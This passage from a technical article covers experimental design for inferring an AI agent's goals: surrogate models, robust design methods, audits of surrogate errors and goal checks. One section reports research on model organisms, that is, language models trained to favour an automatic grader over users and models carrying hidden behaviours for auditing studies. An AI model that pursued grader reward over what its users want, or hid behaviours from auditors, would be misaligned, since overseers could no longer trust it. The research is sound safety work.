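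In another case study, on ammonia synthesis, each simulation allowed up to 40 further experiments. With the original models, the Box–Hill and Buzzi-Ferraris scores each led to the right model in 81 percent of cases, and the Akaike score did so every time. When Olofsson and colleagues picked experiments at random but kept the same decision rules, the success rates were 2, 10 and 73 percent. Gaussian processes performed similarly to the original models, at 86, 79 and 100 percent.

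These comparisons did not include the Hunter–Reiner score, so they don't show how much the allowance for uncertainty improved on plain disagreement. The true model was also always among the candidates. An engineer who doubts a Gaussian process can check it by running the model it approximates, but an experimenter with a goal surrogate has no original model to run.

### What wide predictions cost

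Uncertain predictions lower the expected information gain of good tests as well as bad ones, so an experimenter who distrusts the surrogates on every test will find none worth running. In the maze where the surrogates predict 0.95 and 0.05, the expected information gain is 0.71 bits with full trust in the surrogates, 0.15 bits with 50 percent trust and 0.006 bits with 10 percent.

Goals also become hard to refute. Suppose the agent seeks the coin and the surrogates are right about that maze, but the experimenter trusts them only 30 percent. If the agent goes left in 95 of 100 runs, the odds in favor of the coin goal reach only about 9 to 1. If it goes left in 950 of 1,000, they reach about 26 to 1. A right-end seeker with an unforeseen habit could have produced the same results, and more runs in the same maze can't rule that out.

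Using different mazes helps more. If the surrogates' errors are independent from one maze to the next, each run in which the agent does what the coin surrogate favors multiplies the odds by 1.74, so a single run in each of four such mazes can also bring them to 9 to 1. The experimenter should spread the runs over many kinds of maze.

The danger is greatest when φ is so flexible that it can explain any behavior. If right-end seekers might have any habit at all, they might go left whenever the coin is on the left. A method called T-optimal design deals with this directly. As Mogalle, Seufert and colleagues (2022), in *Computing T-optimal designs via nested semi-infinite programming and twofold adaptive discretization*, explain, it fixes one model, adjusts the other to imitate it as closely as possible, and only then measures the gap. The design is the set of tests xᵢ and weights wᵢ that maximizes

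min over φ of Σ wᵢ × [f₁(xᵢ) − f₂(xᵢ, φ)]².

Suppose one model predicts x² for x between −1 and 1, and another predicts an unknown constant. With a single test, the constant can always match the first model's prediction, so the gap is zero. With tests at x = 0 and x = 1, the first model predicts 0 and 1. If the tests have equal weight, the best constant is 0.5, which leaves a squared gap of 0.25 at each. Mogalle and colleagues note that an optimal design never needs more tests than the number of adjustable quantities plus one.

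For goals, this suggests choosing tests in sets. If the coin is on the left and the agent goes left, it may just prefer left turns. Adding a mirror-image maze with the coin on the right removes this ambiguity, because a fixed preference for left turns can't lead the agent to the coin in both mazes. But if φ allows a separate habit for every maze, no set of mazes can distinguish such habits from coin-seeking.

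The experimenter therefore has to limit φ. Olofsson and colleagues recommend using the physical meaning of a model's parameters to narrow their range. Similarly, the experimenter can count an agent as having a goal only if it behaves in certain ways, such as taking a coin one safe step away.

Sometimes two hypotheses are too close to separate. In a case study of biochemical networks, the predictions of two of the four models often differed by less than the noise. Even with up to 100 further experiments, the Box–Hill score led to the right model in 16 percent of cases, and 76 percent remained undecided. When Olofsson and colleagues removed the model nearly identical to the true one, the success rate rose to 90 percent.

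The estimated uncertainty can also be wrong. In a case study of fluid mixing, Olofsson and colleagues compared two ways of computing the variance from the Gaussian processes. The more elaborate one, which also used the curvature of the predictions, had done better on ammonia. But when one of the mixing models was true, using it with the Akaike score led to the wrong model in 41 percent of cases. The simpler version made no such errors. A goal surrogate's variance is harder to check, and the search tends to select tests where that variance is too small.

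### Preparing for the worst case within a budget

Averaging over φ covers only the errors that the experimenter has thought of. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, treat other errors as the moves of an opponent. The experimenter chooses a test, and the opponent then replaces the assumed model with the true process that makes the test least informative. Without a limit, the opponent could make every test useless. They therefore limit how far the true process can lie from the assumed model:

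choose the test that maximizes min over q of gain(x, q), subject to D(q ‖ p) ≤ ρ.

Here p is the assumed joint distribution of the unknowns and the results, and q is the opponent's replacement. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and ρ is the budget. If the experimenter chooses tests at random, the budget applies to the average over those tests.

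The solution depends on a number α between 0 and 1. A larger budget gives a smaller α. At α = 1 the score is the ordinary expected information gain, and as α approaches 0 every score falls to zero. When α is close to 1,

robust gain ≈ expected information gain − (1 − α)/2 × variance of the information gained.

The score thus penalizes tests whose yield varies greatly from one result to another. The same mathematics changes the update to

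p(g | a) ∝ p(g) × q(a | x, g)^α,

which weakens each piece of evidence. At α = 0.5, a likelihood ratio of 19 shrinks to its square root, about 4.4.

Abdulsamad and colleagues tested the method on two problems, each with 10,000 simulated experiments. The first was to fit a straight line when extreme errors were more common than the model assumed. The second was a trial comparing success rates in two groups, with results more variable than the model assumed. The table gives the typical error of the final estimates.

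| α | Line, random tests | Line, chosen tests | Trial, random tests | Trial, chosen tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (standard) | 0.682 | 0.257 | 0.109 | 0.106 |
| 0.115 | 0.478 | 0.250 | 0.090 | 0.071 |
| 0.056 | 0.462 | 0.247 | 0.101 | 0.075 |

In the trial, the standard method was barely better than random choice, while the robust method at α = 0.115 reduced the error by a third. With the line, the standard method was already good, and the robust method improved on it by only a few percent. On both problems, the standard method's intervals contained the true value much less often than they should have, and lower values of α corrected this.

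The experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data, and Abdulsamad and colleagues leave open how to adjust it as results come in. They also warn that planning for the worst case can make designs too conservative. In a version of the trial with 100 people, the standard method put 41 of them in one group. At α = 0.147 and below, the robust method put nobody in that group. The average error still fell, from 0.106 to 0.071, but such a trial provides no evidence about one of the two success rates.

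More basically, the method doesn't distinguish strange mazes from ordinary ones when applied to goal tests. At α = 0.5, the bad maze with predictions of 0.95 and 0.05 scores 0.48 bits, and the good one with 0.9 and 0.1 scores 0.32 bits. Both scores are lower than before, but the search still picks the bad maze. Repeated runs also remain a problem. Ten moves to the left in the bad maze would give odds of about 2.5 million to 1, far less than 6 trillion to 1, but the true odds are even. An experimenter could average over φ first and use α only to protect against further errors.

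### Replacing the likelihood

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, do not require the update to use a probability at all. They use a loss function ℓ, which measures how badly a hypothesis fits a result y. For unknowns θ, such as an agent's preferences, the updated belief is

p(θ | x, y) ∝ p(θ) × exp(−ω × ℓ(θ, x, y)).

The learning rate ω sets how strongly the data count. If ℓ is the negative logarithm of the likelihood and ω is 1, this is Bayes' rule. With the same loss and a smaller ω, it is the weakened update from the maximin method. Other losses give less weight to results far from what the model predicts. In one version, the weight is proportional to

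1 ÷ √(1 + (y − center)²/c²),

so a result three times the width c away from the center gets about a third of the full weight.

The score for a test is the average change in belief under this new update:

score(x) = ∫ D(updated belief ‖ prior) × w(x, y) dy.

The weights w sum to one over all results, like probabilities, but they come from the loss function. A result that looks like contamination therefore has less influence on both the choice of test and the conclusion.

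Barlas and colleagues tried the method on four problems. In one, they chose five times at which to measure the level of a drug in blood. The table gives the distance between the predicted and the true distribution of results, where 0 is a perfect match. In the column for outliers, each measurement had a 50 percent chance of being shifted downward.

| Choice of tests and update | Model correct | Outliers | Wrong noise |
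|---|---|---|---|
| Standard tests, standard update | 0.11 | 0.52 | 0.24 |
| Random tests, generalized update | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Standard tests, generalized update | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.24 |
| Generalized tests and update | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.20 |

With outliers, most of the improvement came from the update and a smaller part from the choice of tests. But when the model was correct, the error tripled. A higher learning rate makes this increase smaller but often weakens the protection against outliers.

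Another of the four problems, closer to inferring a goal, was to learn a simulated agent's preferences from ten questions about how strongly it preferred one basket of goods to another. With outliers in the answers, the typical error was 0.205 for the standard method and 0.150 for the generalized one. Random questions combined with the generalized update had an error of 0.155, so choosing the questions carefully added almost nothing. When the model was correct, random questions had the lowest average error, at 0.131, compared with 0.139 for the generalized method and 0.144 for the standard one.

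Barlas and colleagues tested only outliers and wrong assumptions about noise, not models that predict the wrong typical result, as a surrogate does when it misjudges a maze. An agent that does something neither surrogate predicted would look like an outlier, so the generalized update could discount the strongest evidence that both surrogates are wrong. The false verdict raises the opposite problem, because the 900 of 1,000 runs in which the agent goes left match the coin surrogate's prediction. Those runs don't look like outliers, so a rule that discounts outliers gives them full weight.

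## How can the surrogates be checked at the tests they select?

Allowing for uncertainty in the surrogates' predictions protects the experimenter only if the allowance is large enough at the selected tests. Measuring surrogate error at those tests would check this directly. Checking the surrogates on ordinary tests is easier but can miss the errors that the search finds.

### Checking winners instead of random tests

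Suppose the surrogates badly exaggerate the gap at 1 in 1,000 possible tests. A random sample of 100 tests has a 90 percent chance of containing none of these tests, which would make the surrogates look reliable. But a search through 1,000 tests has a 63 percent chance of including at least one. If exaggerated gaps outrank all others, the search will then select one of these tests.

Ma and Zhao calculate how many checks it would take to rule this out. If a surrogate exaggerates a fraction p of candidates by more than some tolerance, the chance that the candidate selected from N is one of them can be as high as 1 − (1 − p)^N. To keep this chance below 5 percent when N is 1,000, p must be below about 0.005 percent. To be 95 percent confident that p is that low, an experimenter would need to check about 58,000 random candidates and find none exaggerated beyond the tolerance.

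An alternative is to repeat the whole selection. In each round, the experimenter draws a fresh pool of 1,000 candidates, uses the surrogate to select one, and checks only that one. If 59 rounds in a row pass, the experimenter can be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below 5 percent, because a surrogate with a 5 percent failure rate would pass all 59 less than 5 percent of the time. But even a surrogate that fails 1 percent of the time would pass all 59 only 55 percent of the time, so the experimenter may prefer to run 93 rounds and allow at most one failure, which gives the same confidence.

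This audit guards against exaggerated gaps, but it does not show that the search found the best test, or even one close to it. For that stronger guarantee, Ma and Zhao compare each winner with one new random candidate and count how often the random one is better by more than a tolerance. Any of the 1,000 candidates in a pool might have been better, so this rate must be below 5 percent divided by 1,000, or 0.005 percent.

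The table gives the number of checks each guarantee requires for 1,000 candidates, a 5 percent failure rate and 95 percent confidence, assuming no check fails.

| Guarantee | What the experimenter checks | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| The search rarely picks an exaggerated gap | Random tests | About 58,000 |
| The search rarely picks an exaggerated gap | Winners of fresh searches | 59 |
| The search rarely misses a much better test | One winner and one random test per round | About 120,000 |

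Ma and Zhao prove that, in the worst case, no other kind of audit can provide the stronger guarantee much more efficiently. Even perfect predictions can fail to meet this guarantee, because a new random candidate is sometimes better than the best of the previous 1,000. But a goal experiment rarely needs it. If the predicted gap is 0.9 and the surrogates exaggerate it by at most 0.2, the true gap is at least 0.7, so the test is good even if a better one exists.

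### How well the audit worked

Ma and Zhao tried their audits on three problems where they knew the true value of every candidate. The candidates were 1,152 settings of one learning algorithm, 576 settings of another and 15,625 designs for an image-recognition network. They fitted 432 surrogates of six types, 216 on random examples and 216 on examples from the worse half of the candidates. Each surrogate then selected winners from pools of 100 candidates, and Ma and Zhao measured how far the winners fell short of the best candidate in the pool.

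In the six combinations of problem and training data, the audit that compares winners with random candidates had a rank correlation of 0.89 to 0.99 with this shortfall. R², the usual measure of average accuracy, had a correlation of 0.33 to 0.80. These figures somewhat overstate the audit's advantage, because with so many rounds the audit measures almost the same thing as the shortfall. With only 120 rounds, the audit's correlation was 0.80 to 0.94, still higher than that of R² in every combination.

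Average accuracy is not enough to check a surrogate at the tests it selects. Two surrogates of the same type, trained in the same way, each exaggerated about 25 percent of random candidates. When they selected from pools of 1,000, one never picked an exaggerated candidate and the other always did. An audit therefore applies only to the trained surrogate it examined, and an experimenter who retrains the surrogates has to audit them again.

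Ma and Zhao also looked for warning signs that need no checks. For linear models, the distance between the top-ranked candidates and the training data identified the bad surrogates almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.97, but for models built from decision trees it was no better than guessing.

### Recomputing the predictions

In these experiments, checking a candidate meant looking up its true performance. In a goal experiment, nobody can look up the true gap in the selected maze, so the experimenter has to use a stand-in.

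One way to check the surrogates is to compare their predictions with more accurate ones. For a handful of selected tests, the experimenter can use methods that would be too slow for thousands, such as training new surrogates for longer or using a simulator to plan the best route for each goal. A limited literature search found no study of how well this works for goal tests.

Recomputing a surrogate's choice with a planner can reveal errors that come from too little training. If a coin surrogate goes left only because it never learned to recognize a dead end, the planner will choose differently, and the experimenter can drop the test.

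The experimenter learns less when the new prediction agrees with the old one. In the maze that produced false verdicts earlier, real agents with either goal usually avoid the passage on the right because it resembles one that led to enemies. A planner lacks this habit, so it would always send the coin-seeker left and the right-end seeker right, which raises the predicted gap from 0.9 to 1.

Extra training in the selected maze has a similar drawback, because it gives the surrogates experience that the real agent lacks.

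Ma and Zhao give an extreme example of a procedure that treats predictions as measurements. A surrogate ranks two candidates in the wrong order, and the procedure counts each repeated prediction as new data. Its confidence in that ranking rises until it certifies the worse candidate without a single real check.

### Agents with planted goals

The other stand-in is an agent that the experimenter has trained to have a known goal, which AI safety researchers call a model organism. The experimenter trains some organisms to seek the coin and others to seek the right end, runs them in the selected maze and compares how often they go left. With 100 runs per goal, the standard error of the measured gap is at most about 0.07. An audit of 59 winning mazes then takes 11,800 runs, which is feasible for small maze agents.

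Model organisms, like surrogates, are policies trained for known goals. If the experimenter trains both in the same way, the audit finds only errors that vary with the random seed. The organisms are more useful if the experimenter repeats the real agent's training as closely as possible and changes only what is needed to plant the goal.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, agents learned to reach an object of a certain color and shape in a maze, and some then learned to reach a different one. When later given a choice between pairs of objects, agents trained on a second goal still valued features of the first, and reversing the order of training could change their preferences significantly. A model organism trained from scratch to seek coins may therefore behave differently in an unfamiliar maze from an agent that learned to seek coins after other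 training.

These effects were partly predictable. A simple model that used only each agent's training history, and was fitted to agents with one goal, also predicted the preferences of agents trained on two. However, the study included only one agent for each training history.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, used planted goals to check a method for measuring language models' goals. The method tests whether a model does what users or developers want or what it believes an automatic grader rewards. Because these usually coincide, the researchers separated them by training two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards one coding style and users prefer another. In the other set, the two styles are swapped. The difference in style between the trained copies indicates whose preference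 the model follows.

The method was tested on three organisms, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please the company's leadership. Because these goals were planted, the results showed that an early version of the test, in which the documents described only one party's preference, was faulty. The organisms changed their style by about the same amount whichever party the documents described, because they took any party's preference as a hint about what their own target wanted.

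The revised method favored the planted goal in 33 of 36 comparisons. In the other three, the organism trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute these misses to the organism, because the original model already favored the grader and separate checks showed that this organism had learned its goal least well. Their explanation is plausible, but the Duhem-Quine problem applies here too, since a miss could result from a flaw in either the measurement or the organism.

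Experimenters therefore need to check planted goals too. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviors, to compare methods of finding such behaviors. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) tested whether 13 AuditBench models showed their behaviors in more than half of the situations meant to trigger them, and clearly more often than an ordinary model. Only seven met both criteria, which were fixed in advance. *How to train your model organism* (2026) argues that a model with a planted behavior should also remain as capable as the model it was made from, which several earlier studies did not check.

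The way researchers plant a behavior also affects how easy it is to find. In *AuditBench*, an automated investigator with the best tool found the behavior in 58 percent of runs overall, but in more than 80 percent when the models had learned it from documents describing it. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) trained 61 small models in seven ways and adjusted the training so that models with the same planted behavior showed it about equally often. The success rates of tools that examine a network's internal activity still varied widely with the training method. Neither study tested goals by predicted disagreement, but both suggest that experimenters should plant each goal in several ways.

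### Can any of the hypotheses explain the result?

After running the agent, the experimenter can check whether any hypothesis fits its behavior. Posterior probabilities can't show this, because they add up to one however badly all the hypotheses fit. Olofsson and colleagues describe a chi-squared test that Buzzi-Ferraris and Forzatti proposed alongside their score for choosing experiments. If a model is correct, its prediction errors should be no larger than noise would explain. The test divides each squared error by the noise variance and adds up the results. If the sum is too large, the experimenter discards the model, even if no other model is left.

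When the outcomes are counts, the usual form is

χ² = Σ (observed − expected)² ÷ expected,

where the sum runs over the possible actions. With two actions, a value above 3.84 rejects the hypothesis at the 5 percent level.

Alternatively, the experimenter can add "none of these" to the list of hypotheses. Suppose each of the two goals has a prior probability of 45 percent and "none of these" has 10 percent. Suppose also that, under "none of these", the agent goes left with a fixed probability that is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Every possible number of left moves in n runs then has probability 1 ÷ (n + 1) under that hypothesis.

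The table shows both checks applied to the maze with the false verdict, where the coin surrogate predicts 0.95 and the agent goes left 90 percent of the time.

| Runs | Left moves | χ² for the coin surrogate | Rejected? | Probability of "none of these" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 18 | 1.1 | No | 5% |
| 100 | 90 | 5.3 | Yes | 12% |
| 1,000 | 900 | 52.6 | Yes | Over 99.9% |

Both checks easily reject the right-end surrogate in every row. After 100 runs, the χ² test also rejects the coin surrogate, but "none of these" is still unlikely because its vague prediction gives little probability to any particular count.

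With enough runs, the χ² test also rejects surrogates whose errors hardly matter. For example, if a surrogate predicts a probability of 0.95 and the true probability is 0.94, 10,000 runs give a χ² of about 21. The experimenter should therefore decide in advance how large an error is acceptable.

Neither check can detect every false verdict. A right-end seeker that happens to go left 95 percent of the time behaves exactly as the coin surrogate predicts, and only organisms or other mazes can reveal that mistake.

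Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, use a more gradual check. They estimate the goal together with β, the parameter in the Boltzmann formula that measures how closely behavior follows a goal. Suppose a person pushes a robot's arm to keep a cup close to the table, but none of the robot's candidate goals involves the distance to the table. Every goal then fits only with a low β, which is a sign that the right one is missing. Bobu and colleagues acknowledge that a flexible set of goals may explain such behavior as slight noise, and that only a large and varied set of observations would expose the problem.

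### Mixing in random tests

Random mazes rarely separate the goals, but they show how well the surrogates predict the agent when no search has selected for their errors. If every surrogate predicts badly on random mazes, the list of goals or the training of the surrogates is probably at fault. If one surrogate predicts well on random mazes but none does on selected ones, the selection is the more likely cause of the errors.

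Random mazes can also reveal behavior that the search would miss, such as opening a closed door that both surrogates ignore. If 5 percent of mazes have such a door, there is a 64 percent chance that at least one of 20 random mazes has one.

The literature search found no study of random tests in goal inference. The nearest evidence comes from Ma and Zhao, who compared ways of choosing examples to train a surrogate. On a difficult problem, a surrogate trained on random examples could pass the stronger audit after 600 labels, while one trained on the highest-rated candidates needed 1,800. But when they repaired an existing surrogate, correcting its highest predictions first restored the guarantee after 50 to 530 corrections, while random corrections had not restored it after 6,400. This suggests using both random and highest-rated tests, although these experiments did not involve agents or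 goals.

### From shortlist to verdict

Ma and Zhao recommend counting only real measurements as evidence, though predictions may be used to choose what to try next. In one of their searches, a good surrogate cut the number of measurements needed from 204 to 94. A biased surrogate slowed most of the search but did not make the measured results less reliable. In a goal experiment, the organisms' behavior has to serve as the measurements, so the procedure below is only as good as the organisms.

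1. Fix the candidate goals, the prior probability of "none of these", the smallest useful gap (say 0.5) and the budget.
2. Train several organisms for each goal, and keep those that pass simple tests, such as taking a coin one safe step away. Stop if this fails for any goal.
3. Audit the search on the winners from 59 fresh pools. If the organisms' gap is much smaller than predicted at any of them, improve the surrogates and repeat the audit.
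4. Search for tests to use on the real agent. Recompute the predictions for the top 20 and drop any test whose gap shrinks sharply.
5. Run the organisms on the remaining tests and keep every test with a large enough gap. Stop if there are none.
6. Run the organisms again on the tests that are left. The new runs remove the bias from lucky results in step 5.
7. Run the real agent on these tests and on some random mazes.
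8. Check whether each goal fits the results, and update the probabilities. Use the organisms' rates from step 6 as predictions, with a margin for differences between organisms that share a goal.

Olofsson and colleagues describe stopping such an experiment when one model remains, when the test has rejected every model, or when the budget runs out. A goal experiment should stop with one remaining goal only if that goal fits the agent's behavior in several kinds of maze, including the random ones. If the budget runs out before then, the verdict is "undecided", even if one goal has a high posterior probability.

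If the experimenter rejects every goal, more runs in the same mazes will not help. The next step is to study what the agent did and revise the surrogates or the list of goals. Any goal added at this stage needs new tests, because the experimenter chose it to fit the old results.
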